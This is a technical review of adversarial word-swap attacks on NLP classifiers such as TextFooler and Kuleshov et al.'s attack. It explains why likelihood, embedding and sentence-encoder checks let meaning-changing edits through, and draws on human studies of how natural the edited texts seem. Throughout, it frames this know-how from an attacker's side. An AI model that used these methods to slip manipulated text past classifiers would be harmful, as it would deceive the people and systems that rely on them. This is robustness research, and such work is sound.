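For comparison, a single human rating correlated with the average of the others at about 0.67. The square of a correlation is the share of variation a score explains, so the trigram model's log-probability explains about 9% of the variation in acceptability and SLOR about 17%. Both figures are low for a tool meant to keep text natural. However, they were measured across unrelated sentences, and the framework of Hu and colleagues implies that comparing an edit with its original should work better.

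Subtracting frequency without dividing by length made the scores worse. Most words are more likely in context than on their own, so the difference grows with sentence length and the score favours long sentences. *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) reports better results from subtraction alone and suggests that whether dividing by length helps may depend on the language. For misspelled text, it describes correcting the spelling before scoring and then adjusting the score for the number of mistakes. An attacker could try something similar on spam, where Kuleshov and colleagues switched off the bound.

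Lau and colleagues take their results as evidence that people's knowledge of grammar may be probabilistic. Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues, in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, question the logic of that argument, including its use of graded ratings as the standard. Lappin and Lau, in *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, maintain that acceptability comes in degrees and that models trained on ordinary text can predict it fairly well. An attacker doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the ratings matter to an attack whatever they reveal about the mind.

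### What the correction would repair in the bound

None of these researchers applied their scores to adversarial edits, but the effect on the bound is easy to work out. A swap leaves the number of words unchanged, so dividing by length only rescales the limit, with the drawbacks for short and long texts described earlier. Subtracting frequency makes a real difference. If the attacker replaces w with w′, all the other words cancel from log U, and the corrected change is

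log P(x′) − log P(x) − [log U(w′) − log U(w)]

In the table of swaps, this correction adds back the 3.0 nats that "delectable" lost for being rare and subtracts the 4.6 nats that "asked" and "ask" gained for being common. "Delectable" and "asked" then show no change and pass, while both swaps to "ask" drop by 6 nats and fail. The correction works this well only because, in these invented numbers, every word is exactly as rare in its sentence as in English generally, and "ask" and "asked" are equally common. Real words vary more. For example, "inclement" is rare in English but quite likely before "weather", and the corrected score should favour it there and penalise it before "service".

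Subtracting the full frequency probably goes too far. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced SLOR with a more flexible score,

(log P(s) − β log U(s) + γ) / n

and estimated β and γ from human ratings of 1,450 example sentences from a linguistics journal. SLOR is the special case with β = 1 and γ = 0. For every model they tested, the best β was below 1, which means that SLOR overcorrects for frequency. The best γ was always positive, so dividing by length overcorrects too. For the two largest models in one family, the flexible score raised the correlation with human ratings by up to 0.17 over SLOR and 0.33 over the plain log-probability. From their other figures, the best correlation works out at roughly 0.66.

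In a word swap, γ/n cancels, leaving only β. With β at 0.7, the score falls by 0.9 nats for the swap to "delectable" and rises by 1.4 for the correct swap to "asked", so both pass. Replacing "inquired" with "ask" lowers the score by 4.6 and still fails. A partial correction could therefore repair the examples as well as a full one, while giving very rare words less of an advantage.

Correcting for word frequency could also let ungrammatical substitutions pass. Hu and colleagues note that one could defeat a frequency-corrected score by choosing grammatical sentences with common words and ungrammatical ones with rare words. An attack could do something similar by accident. For example, the Spanish word "mala" appears among the neighbours of "bad". A trigram model that has never seen "mala" in a given context may fall back on the word's overall frequency. The correction then cancels nearly the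 whole drop in log-probability, and "mala" passes unless "bad" fitted its context especially well. The uncorrected bound would correctly reject "mala", though only because the word is rare.

The correction also leaves all the swaps in one shared budget, so a gain from one swap can still offset a loss from another. Lau and colleagues tested a score that instead judges a sentence by its worst word, after dividing each word's log-probability by the logarithm of its overall frequency. On 133 short examples from a syntax textbook, this score correlated with human ratings at 0.45 under the trigram model, compared with 0.37 for SLOR. They suggest that it did well because each example usually has a single error at a particular word.

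Bad swaps are also local, so a limit on the worst word might suit an attacker better than a limit on the total. But the worst-word score is unreliable. Its correlation on the same examples fell to 0.02 under the neural model, and it did worse than SLOR on the translated sentences with both models.

### What a stronger language model changes

A trigram model misses any error that depends on words further back, and it has to rely on smoothing when a phrase is new. Both problems are smaller in modern neural models. Hu and colleagues expect better models to have a lower ε, so that each error lowers the log-probability more. Halving ε adds 0.7 nats to the drop, which makes it harder for a more common word to offset it. They also expect better models to differ less in the probabilities they give to plausible messages.

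Tjuatja and colleagues' results fit this. They tested models with 14 million to 30 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally agreed better with human ratings. The larger models also needed less correction for frequency, because they were better at predicting rare words from context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but may be quite likely in the middle of a chemistry article. But every model still needed a substantial correction, and the best correlation with human ratings was well below 0.86, the correlation between two groups of human raters.

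Some of the frequency effect will remain however good the model becomes, because a language model should learn how often people use each word. People write "he" more often than "Cordelia" and "delicious" more often than "delectable". A perfect model of English would reproduce those differences exactly, and the bound would still count them as damage to the text. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, Llama-3-70B had over 500 times as many parameters as GPT-2, but its AUC still did not exceed 0.75.

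A large model brings two further risks for this purpose. Its larger training text is more likely to contain the attacker's original message, which skews the comparison as described earlier. The model may also be too good at predicting rare words, so a word it predicts easily might still make a person pause. Tjuatja and colleagues cite Oh and Schuler (2023), who found that larger models match human reading times less well and later traced this mainly to rare words.

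Instead of relying on probability, an attacker with a strong model could ask it whether the edited text is grammatical, which works even if the company that runs the model does not reveal probabilities. Hu and colleagues object that this method understates models' knowledge of grammar, since the answer also depends on the model's ability to interpret the question. The experiments they cite are from 2023 and 2024, so newer models may answer more reliably.

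Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked instead at the model's internal vectors. For each sentence, they took the vector that the last layer computes at the final punctuation mark. They averaged these vectors separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and used the direction between the two averages as a probe. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its vector points towards the grammatical side.

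They built the probe from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on 67 datasets that each target a particular grammatical contrast. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it beat a probe built from shuffled labels by at least 5 percentage points, so a successful probe may still make many mistakes. The probe succeeded on 13% of the datasets in the smallest of their 25 models, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% in a model with 14 billion.

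To check that the probe was not only detecting probability, Li and Kim trained a version on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that had learned only to recognise probable text would have failed on new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. Large models therefore seem to hold information about grammar that is mostly separate from how likely a sentence is, and the bound does not use this information directly.

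A probe could in principle judge "delectable" and "ask" on grammar alone, but it would not yet be a clear improvement on probability. When Li and Kim compared sentences in pairs, the probe did up to 13 points worse than probability in small models and up to 7 points better in large ones. Probes built from grammatical contrasts also worked on about 11% of the datasets that varied plausibility, truth or other features instead of grammar, so they don't fully separate grammar from those features. Li and Kim also tested the probe on sentences that nobody had selected to get past it. An attack that used the probe as its constraint would keep the errors that the probe missed.

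## The embedding check on meaning and how the two checks divide the work

Even a likelihood check that corrects for word frequency will often accept a swap of "good" for "bad". To protect the meaning, *Adversarial Examples for Natural Language Classification Problems* adds a second constraint:

‖v − v′‖₂ < γ₁

Here v and v′ are "thought vectors" for the original and edited texts, and the double bars denote the straight-line distance between them. A thought vector is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, designed so that texts with similar meanings have vectors close together. The paper uses the simplest of many ways to compute one, averaging the text's word vectors, and sets γ₁ to 0.2.

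### What an average leaves out

"The food was good, not bad" and "the food was bad, not good" contain the same six words. If each word below stands for its vector, both sentences have the thought vector

v = (the + food + was + good + not + bad) / 6

The distance between them is zero, so the edit passes at any γ₁ even though it reverses the opinion. Both sentences are ordinary English, unlike a jumble of words, so the edit might pass the language-model check too.

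The attack could turn one of these sentences into the other only by replacing "good" with "bad" and "bad" with "good", and whether it can do that depends on its list of replacements.

### How counter-fitting separates synonyms from antonyms

Ordinary word vectors would give a poor list of replacement words. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, looked up nearest neighbours in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors learned from which words occur together. The five nearest to "east" were "west", "north", "south", "southeast" and "northeast". The neighbours of "expensive" included "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

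Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts existing vectors using lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance between two words as d = 1 − cos θ, which is 0 if their vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. It then minimises the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d). This pushes the two words apart until they are at right angles.
- For each pair of synonyms, d. This pulls the two words together.
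- For each pair of words that started close together, max(0, d − d₀), where d₀ is their original distance. This discourages old neighbours from drifting apart, which keeps what the vectors had already learned.

The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. Afterwards, the neighbours of "east" were "eastward", "eastern" and "easterly". "Cheaper" and "inexpensive" were no longer among the five nearest neighbours of "expensive", but the verb "afford" now was.

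Mrkšić and colleagues tested the vectors on SimLex-999, a set of 999 word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning. Counter-fitting raised the correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58 for GloVe and from 0.69 to 0.74 for another set of vectors, Paragram. A single annotator's ranking correlates with the human ranking at 0.78 on average. The 2018 attack used the counter-fitted GloVe vectors, the weaker of the two sets.

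Counter-fitting left some bad neighbours in place, such as "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride", which the original Paragram vectors wrongly treated as near-synonyms. Weekdays pose a similar problem. "Monday" and "Thursday" are not opposites, so a list of antonyms is unlikely to include them, and the third penalty discourages any neighbours from moving apart. This probably explains why the attack could change the day in a news story.

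Mrkšić and colleagues declared all the cuisines to be antonyms of one another, which let a dialogue system tell a request for Chinese food from one for Indian food. An attacker could do the same for weekdays, job titles or politicians.

### How loose the limit on the average is

Suppose that every word vector has length 1, that the text has n words and that the attack replaces k of them. Unchanged words cancel when one average is subtracted from the other, so

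v′ − v = (sum of the k differences between new and old word vectors) / n

Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, so replacing k of the n words moves the average by at most 2k/n. With γ₁ at 0.2, an edit that changes fewer than a tenth of the words always passes the check, whatever the replacements are. In a 150-word review, the attack could replace any 14 words with any others.

The limit is even looser if the replacements are related to the originals. Two unit vectors with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart, which gives the following shares.

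| Cosine between each word and its replacement | Distance between them | Share of words the attack can change without risk of failing |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (opposite directions) | 2.00 | just under 10% |
| 0 (counter-fitting's target for antonyms) | 1.41 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 45% |

These shares assume the worst case, in which every swap pushes the average in the same direction. Swaps that push in different directions partly cancel. Unrelated directions in a space of several hundred dimensions are roughly at right angles to one another. If the differences are all at right angles, k swaps of length √2 move the average by only √(2k)/n. An attack that replaces half the words then moves it by 1/√n, which is below 0.2 for any text longer than 25 words, so a review of that length could have half its words replaced with unrelated ones and still pass.

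These results come from arithmetic under stated assumptions, not from an experiment. The limit would be five times stricter for vectors of length 5, and the paper does not give the length of its vectors. But if they had length 1, the check could rarely have rejected anything, since the attack replaced only about 10% of the words on average. In that case, meaning is preserved mainly by restricting replacements to the list of candidates. This fits the 2021 version by Kuleshov and colleagues, which describes the vectors as a source of candidates. TextAttack's recipe for the attack copies the 0.2 limit.

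The candidate list is loose because it takes a fixed number of neighbours without requiring them to be close. In the 2018 version, a word with two good synonyms still gets 15 candidates. In one altered Yelp review, "the second worst thai food" became "the second largest thai food", "tasteless dishes" became "dorky dishes", and "chewy" meat became "succulent".

### Four outcomes for one short sentence

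The limit on the average can still reject edits to a very short text, so the table uses four edits of "The service was very good" to show which kinds of edit each check is meant to reject. The distances assume a cosine of 0.8 between "very" and "really", and of 0 between "good" and both "bad" and "purple". These cosines and the changes in log-probability are invented.

| Edited sentence | Distance between averages (limit 0.2) | Change in log-probability (limit 2 nats) | Result |
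|---|---|---|---|
| The service was really good | 0.13 | −0.5 | passes both |
| The service was very purple | 0.28 | −9.0 | fails both |
| The service was very bad | 0.28 | −0.7 | passes only the likelihood check |
| Good very was service the | 0 | −20 | passes only the embedding check |

"Bad" makes a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning, so only the embedding check can stop it. The likelihood check is the only one that can stop the scrambled sentence, which has exactly the right words, or an ill-fitting synonym, as in "inclement service". These examples fit the ablation by Kuleshov and colleagues, in which each check used alone left a different pattern of errors.

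Now suppose the sentence is part of a 50-word review. The changes in log-probability stay about the same, because the rest of the review mostly cancels when the two versions are compared. The embedding distances shrink to a tenth, so "purple" and "bad" both move the average by only 0.03. The likelihood check still rejects "purple", but "bad" now passes both checks.

The likelihood limit applies to a total and the embedding limit to an average, so the first becomes stricter and the second looser as a text gets longer. The same 2 nats must cover more swaps, while each swap moves the average embedding less. In long texts, the likelihood check may therefore reject good synonyms while the embedding check accepts antonyms.

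### Sentence encoders

Many later attacks replace the average with a sentence encoder, a neural network trained to turn a whole sentence into one vector. Because the network processes the words together, its output can depend on their order and on how they combine. The attack then requires the cosine similarity between the two sentence vectors to stay above a threshold.

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built one of the best-known attacks of this kind, TextFooler. It works as follows:

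1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the classifier's output changes. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out very common ones such as "the".
2. Starting with the most influential word, list up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours with a cosine above 0.7, and keep those with the same part of speech.
3. Put each candidate into the text and discard it if the similarity given by the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) is too low.
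4. If any remaining candidate changes the label, choose the one with the highest similarity and stop. Otherwise, choose the one that most lowers the correct label's score and move on to the next word.

Because step 2 sets a minimum cosine similarity, a word with no close neighbours gets no candidates, unlike in the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues. TextFooler has no language model, so it relies on the part-of-speech filter and the encoder to keep the text fluent.

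The encoder does part of that job. In one film review, the attack replaced "melrose place" with "melrose mise" without the encoder and with "melrose spot" when the encoder was used. In another, "their computer animated faces are very expressive" became "their computer animated faces are very diction" without the encoder and "their computer animated face are very affective" with it. The encoder kept out "diction" but allowed "face are", a grammatical error that a good language model should penalise.

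Jin and colleagues also ran the attack on BERT with and without the encoder check. Two of the tasks use film reviews (single sentences from MR and full reviews from IMDB), and two involve judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and MultiNLI).

| | MR | IMDB | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack, with the check | 11.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 9.6% |
| Accuracy under attack, without it | 6.2% | 11.2% | 3.6% | 7.9% |
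| Average similarity to the original, with the check | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Average similarity to the original, without it | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The embedding check prevented the attack from fooling the classifier in at most about 5% of cases and barely changed the average similarity on the two sentence-pair tasks. Either filtering the list of neighbours had already removed most of the bad swaps, or the threshold was too low to remove many more.

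The average similarity of 0.45 on SNLI suggests that finished texts did not have to meet the threshold. According to a later paper by John Morris, TextFooler's threshold was 0.5. If both numbers are on the same scale, many finished texts fell below a limit that every swap had to meet. A possible explanation is that TextFooler's pseudo-code compares each candidate with the current draft, although the prose says it compares each one with the source text. Each swap could then pass while similarity to the source kept falling, just as losses in log-probability can add up when a check tests each swap separately.

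Sentence encoders also become less sensitive as texts get longer, because one word has less effect on the vector. TextFooler counters this by encoding only a window of 15 words around each swap.

### BERTScore

Another option is to compare the texts token by token. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) presents such a measure, designed to grade machine-written text against a human reference. It uses BERT's vectors for words, which depend on the surrounding words, so "shooting" gets different vectors in a sentence about a gun and in one about a camera.

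*BERTScore* is still in use for grading. *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes it among the measures for automatic descriptions of traffic scenes, and sets out the calculation. For each token in the new text, one finds the most similar token in the reference and records their cosine similarity. The average of these values is the precision P. Doing the same from the reference to the new text gives the recall R, and the two combine into

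F = 2PR / (P + R)

Matching tokens should help when an edit changes only one or two words, because each changed word is compared with its own best match. But the final score is an average, so if one token in 20 has a best match of 0.6 and the others match perfectly, the precision is still 0.98. An optional weighting gives rare words more influence, which reduces this problem when the changed word is rare. Antonyms that fit the same context may also have similar vectors, because the model that produces the vectors learned to predict words from their surroundings.

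Zhang and colleagues report that the measure agrees with human judgements better than earlier measures do and is more reliable on paraphrases designed to mislead. Neither finding shows how it performs when an attacker searches for its mistakes.

### When the similarity model makes the mistake

Morris (2020) ran that test in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*. He starts from an ambiguity in how researchers count successful attacks. An edit counts as a success if it changes the classifier's label and the similarity model rates the meaning as unchanged. But if that rating is wrong, the classifier may have been right to change its label. Morris calls an edit that causes an error in the similarity model a second-order adversarial example, and one that causes an error in the classifier while preserving the meaning a first-order example.

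In his main example, the classifier must decide whether a statement follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". It correctly says that "Two men are sitting down" follows and that the edited statement, "Two women are standing down", is a contradiction. USE gives the two statements a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would count the changed answer as an error by the classifier.

To find such cases, Morris tried to change the meaning as much as possible by replacing words with antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary of relations between words. The attack succeeded if it changed at least three words and the embedding similarity stayed above a threshold ε. Each antonym also had to pass TextAttack's GPT-2 likelihood check, with its 2-nat limit.

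The GPT-2 check was a weak constraint because it did not use the words after each swap, so it could not account for "down" coming after "standing".

Morris also ran an ordinary attack with WordNet synonyms, the same GPT-2 limit and the same similarity model. He repeated both attacks at many values of ε and plotted the success rate of the synonym attack against that of the antonym attack. A good similarity model accepts many synonym edits before it accepts many antonym edits, so the area under the curve is larger. His measure, ACCS, divides this area by the product of the two highest success rates. For example, an area of 0.105 with highest rates of 0.7 and 0.3 gives 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.5. A perfect model would score 1, and one that accepts all the antonym edits at the same threshold would score 0.

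He compared USE with BERTScore on three datasets, using three classifiers per dataset and 100 texts per dataset for each attack. The table gives the range of ACCS across the classifiers.

| Dataset | BERTScore | USE |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (sentence pairs) | 0.57–0.59 | 0.68–0.73 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.29–0.41 | 0.42–0.51 |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.38–0.45 | 0.38–0.47 |

USE scored higher than BERTScore in all nine comparisons, but the gaps on Rotten Tomatoes were between 0.001 and 0.039, small enough to be chance with samples of 100. Morris's description of BERTScore as "nearly ineffectual" as a constraint is therefore too strong for Rotten Tomatoes. He also notes that neither model scored especially high.

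The result is surprising because BERTScore had done better on similar material when nobody was attacking it. In an earlier test, Morris used AUC to measure how well each model separated paraphrases from non-paraphrases. USE scored higher on ordinary question pairs (0.83 to 0.76). BERTScore scored higher on pairs that shared most of their words but often differed in meaning (0.66 to 0.61), and on sentences that Morris had altered with synonyms or antonyms (0.71 to 0.64).

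He suggests that BERTScore may be better for changes of one or two words and USE for larger ones, which would matter because his attack changed at least three words. Another possibility is that the two tests measure different things. AUC describes performance on a typical pair, while an attack searches for the pair on which the model does worst, so a model with a higher AUC can still have mistakes that are easier to find.

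Synonym edits succeeded more than twice as often as antonym edits, so Morris infers that most adversarial examples in published attacks may be first-order. The comparison only weakly supports this, because the antonym attack had to change three words, many words have no antonym in WordNet, and the two attacks used different search methods. The count also depends on WordNet synonyms preserving meaning, but a word's synonyms often belong to different senses. In one sample, "disgust" became "horror".

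Some antonym edits may also change the meaning less than Morris assumes, because two reversals can partly cancel. In another sample, a film that "may please those who love" noisy movies became one that "may displease those who hate" them. The classifier still labeled the review negative, and most readers would probably agree with that label.

### Which errors pass both checks, and whether a search finds them

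Language models and word vectors are both trained on the contexts in which words appear. A word that often appears in the same contexts as the original is likely to have a vector close to the original's and a high probability in its place. The two checks therefore tend to make the same mistakes, and an edit that passes one is more likely to pass the other.

The errors that pass both checks are mostly fluent sentences with one detail changed. Some replace a word with another member of the same category, as when "Monday" became "Thursday" or "Obama" became "Gingrich". Others use the wrong sense of a word, as when "chewy" meat became "succulent". Antonyms can also pass if the text is long or the vectors have not been counter-fitted.

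An attack tends to favour these errors because it searches for swaps that change the label, and a competent classifier is more likely to change its label when the meaning changes. Suppose that 200 swaps pass both checks, of which 190 preserve the meaning and 10 do not. If one in 50 of the harmless swaps changes the label, compared with one in two of the harmful ones, the search would find about four harmless swaps that work and five harmful ones. The harmful swaps are only 5% of those permitted but about 57% of the successes. These numbers are invented, but the same effect occurs whenever a change of meaning makes a change of label more likely.

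TextFooler chooses the successful candidate most similar to the original, which should reduce this bias, but only where the encoder distinguishes harmful swaps from harmless ones. A stricter similarity threshold has the same weakness. It removes harmless edits along with harmful ones, and the harmful edits that remain are those the encoder scores least accurately.

A better safeguard is a source of information that does not depend on context, such as the thesaurus used in counter-fitting. A rule against swapping words that WordNet lists as antonyms would block every edit in Morris's antonym attack. It would not block the substitutions "Thursday" and "succulent", because they are not antonyms of the words they replaced.

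## How readers judge edits that pass the checks

An edited text can pass every automatic check and still look odd to a reader or have a different meaning. Morris and colleagues measured how often this happens with two well-known attacks, TextFooler and the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The genetic attack ranks candidate words with a language model, while TextFooler relies on word vectors, parts of speech and a sentence encoder instead. The volunteers in Alzantot and colleagues' own study did not rate how natural the edits sounded.

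### Two attacks, one with a language model

Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on Yelp reviews, full film reviews (IMDB) and single sentences from film reviews (MR). They ran the genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. For each combination of attack and dataset, they picked 100 successful edits at random and collected 10 answers on each from Mechanical Turk workers.

The workers saw the two versions side by side and rated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues wanted an average of at least 4. TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70. On average, only about half of the workers chose the most popular answer.

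Readers' judgments depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues found that people tend to call two texts "similar" if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. The similarity ratings that Kuleshov and colleagues added in the revised version of their 2018 paper may therefore be too high.

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with software instead of readers. LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, applies thousands of hand-written rules, looks for unusual word sequences, and uses language-model perplexity to catch commonly confused words. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's. The paper reports 38% overall. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "can't compares" or "a grates, lanky flick". Across 3,115 texts, errors like "can't compares" rose from 25 before the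 attacks to 328 afterwards.

The genetic attack had a lower error rate than TextFooler, and the gap is similar on IMDB alone, where 52.8% of TextFooler's edits added errors. This does not show that the genetic attack's language model helped, because the two attacks faced different classifiers and the genetic attack also required replacements to have closer word vectors. Either difference could have reduced the number of errors.

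Morris and colleagues also mixed original and edited texts and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. They tested only TextFooler's edits of MR sentences, because longer texts take too long to judge. Workers marked 57% of the edited sentences and 19% of the originals as altered. They were right 69% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The study has no such figure for the attack that used a language model.

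### Thresholds set by readers

Morris and colleagues then asked how strict TextFooler's limits would have to be to satisfy readers. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They used the answers to set the minimum cosine similarity between word vectors at 0.9. They then generated edits with five minimums for the similarity between sentence vectors, from 0.95 to 0.99, and had workers rate 100 edits at each. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning.

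The stricter attack, TFAdjusted, uses both limits and rejects any edit in which LanguageTool finds a new error. The table compares it with the original TextFooler when both attack BERT.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning preserved (1–5), TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Edits with added grammar errors, TextFooler | 52.8% | 61.2% | 28.3% |
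| Edits with added grammar errors, TFAdjusted | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Attack success, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |

The zeros from LanguageTool are expected, since the attack used the same program as a filter. The suspicion test is more informative. Workers could tell edited MR sentences from originals 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

The stricter limits also cut attack success by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset, including two sentence-pair tasks that the workers did not rate. The share of texts that have an acceptable adversarial edit may be higher than the remaining success rate of 5% to 15%, because a limit strict enough to remove most bad edits also removes some good ones, and TFAdjusted considers only single-word swaps.

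The limits on meaning caused nearly all of the fall in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed only the grammar check, success rose by less than 2 points on every dataset. Removing only the limit on word vectors raised it to between 53% and 87%. Once the replacements had to be very close synonyms, few of the remaining edits broke LanguageTool's rules. A likelihood check might also have little left to reject, but the experiment did not include one.

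Strict limits also changed how two search methods compared. TextFooler's reported success rate was higher than the genetic attack's because its constraints were looser, not because its search was better. Under TFAdjusted's limits, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of MR sentences and TextFooler's greedy search on 10.6%, though the genetic search needed about 4,400 queries per text and the greedy search needed 27.

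People also add adversarial edits to a classifier's training data in the hope of making it harder to fool. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the 9,595 MR training sentences, and TFAdjusted produced 825. Training BERT with TextFooler's examples slightly lowered its accuracy on ordinary sentences, while training it with TFAdjusted's better edits slightly raised it. Neither set made BERT significantly more resistant to the two attacks, although Jin and colleagues had reported that TextFooler's examples offered such protection.

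### Comparing a likelihood score with readers' ratings

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, used likelihood to grade finished edits instead of filtering them during the attack. They first tried a BERT model trained to recognise acceptable sentences, but it rated meaningless strings of words as very acceptable. They replaced it with a score based on XLNet, a neural language model:

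score(s) = log P(s) / ((5 + |s|) / 6)^0.8

Here |s| is the length of the text. The denominator reduces the penalty for long texts but does not remove it. The fluency measure is the edited text's score minus the original's, so zero means no change and a negative number means the text became less probable. Apart from the adjustment for length, it is close to the quantity that Kuleshov and colleagues limit.

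They applied it to six attacks and describe none of them as using a language model to filter edits. Crowd workers also rated the edits that three of the attacks, TextFooler, HotFlip and TYC, made to Yelp reviews of up to 50 words. HotFlip and TYC use the classifier's gradients to choose replacements. The workers, who had to pass a quiz, judged 50 edits for each attack at each level of strength, along with 50 unedited reviews. The percentage after each attack's name in the table is the classifier's accuracy under that attack.

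| Texts | Change in likelihood score | Rated natural | Rated as having the original sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reviews | 0 | 72% | 86% |
| TextFooler (74%) | −2.9 | 74% | 69% |
| HotFlip (93%) | −3.7 | 62% | 44% |
| HotFlip (75%) | −7.8 | 48% | 57% |
| TYC (92%) | −14.4 | 30% | 37% |
| TYC (75%) | −20.7 | 28% | 33% |

Among the edited texts, the likelihood score ranks the attacks in the same order as the readers' ratings of naturalness. Xu and colleagues call this good agreement but do not calculate a correlation. The comparison rests on five averages, and the differences between attacks are large, so it cannot show how well the score measures the naturalness of a single edit.

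The sentiment column follows the score less closely. The weaker HotFlip attack changed one word per review. Readers found most of the edited reviews natural, but fewer than half kept their original sentiment. Xu and colleagues say that the attacks partly "cheat" by changing the opinion itself. A likelihood check cannot prevent such changes.

The scores also roughly indicate how strict a 2-nat limit is. The reviews average 34 words, for which the denominator is about 4.5. TextFooler's average change of −2.9 is therefore a fall of about 13 nats, far more than the bound of Kuleshov and colleagues allows. Yet readers found these edits natural about as often as unedited reviews. The conversion is approximate because XLNet and a trigram model would give different numbers, but it suggests that a 2-nat bound on the whole text would reject many edits that readers accept.

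A small change in likelihood does not guarantee quality. In one test, DeepFool, an attack adapted from image classification, produced incoherent text that shared almost no word sequences with the originals. Yet the average change in its likelihood score was +0.5, the best result for any attack at that level of strength. Large gains on some texts may have offset large losses on others, or the new strings may have been predictable to the model. Xu and colleagues treat the result as a sign that the measure is brittle.

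### A larger survey of nine attacks

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people, about half recruited through a crowdsourcing site and the rest through LinkedIn and university networks. The participants read film and Yelp reviews of at most 50 words, altered by nine attacks from the TextAttack library to fool a smaller version of BERT.

Each participant saw five edited texts mixed with five unrelated originals. They chose a sentiment for each text, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether they thought a computer had altered it. They then saw four more edited texts, first with the number of changed words and later next to the originals.

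The study is especially useful here because it includes two attacks that limit how far each swap can lower the log-likelihood. TextAttack's version of the attack by Kuleshov and colleagues uses the GPT-2 check with a limit of 2 nats per swap. FGA, the faster genetic attack by Jia and colleagues, allows a fall of 5 nats per swap. The table shows both alongside some of the study's other attacks.

| | Correct sentiment | Suspected of being altered | Grammar errors added | Clarity (1–4) |
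|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 88.8% | 21.4% | | 3.44 |
| Kuleshov and colleagues | 86.8% | 63.9% | 43.9% | 2.71 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 3.06 |
| IGA, another genetic attack | 87.5% | 59.1% | 47.0% | 2.70 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.72 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% | 2.64 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.60 |

Readers recognised the sentiment of the Kuleshov edits almost as often as that of the originals, but were suspicious of the edits three times as often. When told how many words had changed, they correctly identified 65.9% of the altered words, the highest rate for any of the nine attacks. They were suspicious of edits from TextFooler, which uses no language model, about as often. The 2.4-point difference is well within chance for roughly 200 judgements of each attack. In this test, the Kuleshov attack's GPT-2 check on each swap did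 not make its edits less noticeable than TextFooler's.

The test also put the Kuleshov attack at a disadvantage. Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately included heavily edited texts, and about 63% of the judgements of this attack's edits were of texts with more than a quarter of their words changed. The original attack changed only about 10% of words on average. TextAttack's check could pass such heavy edits because it tests each swap separately, but the original attack's bound on the whole text would probably have rejected most of them. The survey therefore provides little evidence about that bound.

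FGA raised the least suspicion of the nine attacks and produced the clearest texts. However, it can change at most 20% of the words, and suspicion rose with the number of changes. IGA has the same cap, but readers suspected its edits more often. Dyrmishi and colleagues do not list each attack's constraints, so we cannot tell from their results whether FGA's language model explains the difference.

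BAE takes its replacement words from a masked language model, so they can fit the sentence without staying close to the original meaning. Readers suspected BAE's edits less often than those of most other attacks, but they identified the original sentiment only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing.

Participants were probably more suspicious than ordinary readers would be, because the questionnaire said that programs had altered some of the texts. They suspected the unaltered originals 21.4% of the time.

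### Do grammar errors make readers suspicious?

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that grammar errors do not explain suspicion. They report that readers were less likely to think a computer had altered a text when they noticed errors in it (44.6%) than when they did not (73.0%). If that conclusion is right, a check that removed ungrammatical edits would do little to make a message look authentic.

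However, the authors may have reversed the meaning of the answers. The questionnaire asked whether the text followed the rules of grammar, so "yes" meant that the reader saw no grammatical errors. Taken literally, the published table shows that readers suspected 44.6% of the texts they considered grammatical ("yes") and 73.0% of those they considered ungrammatical ("no").

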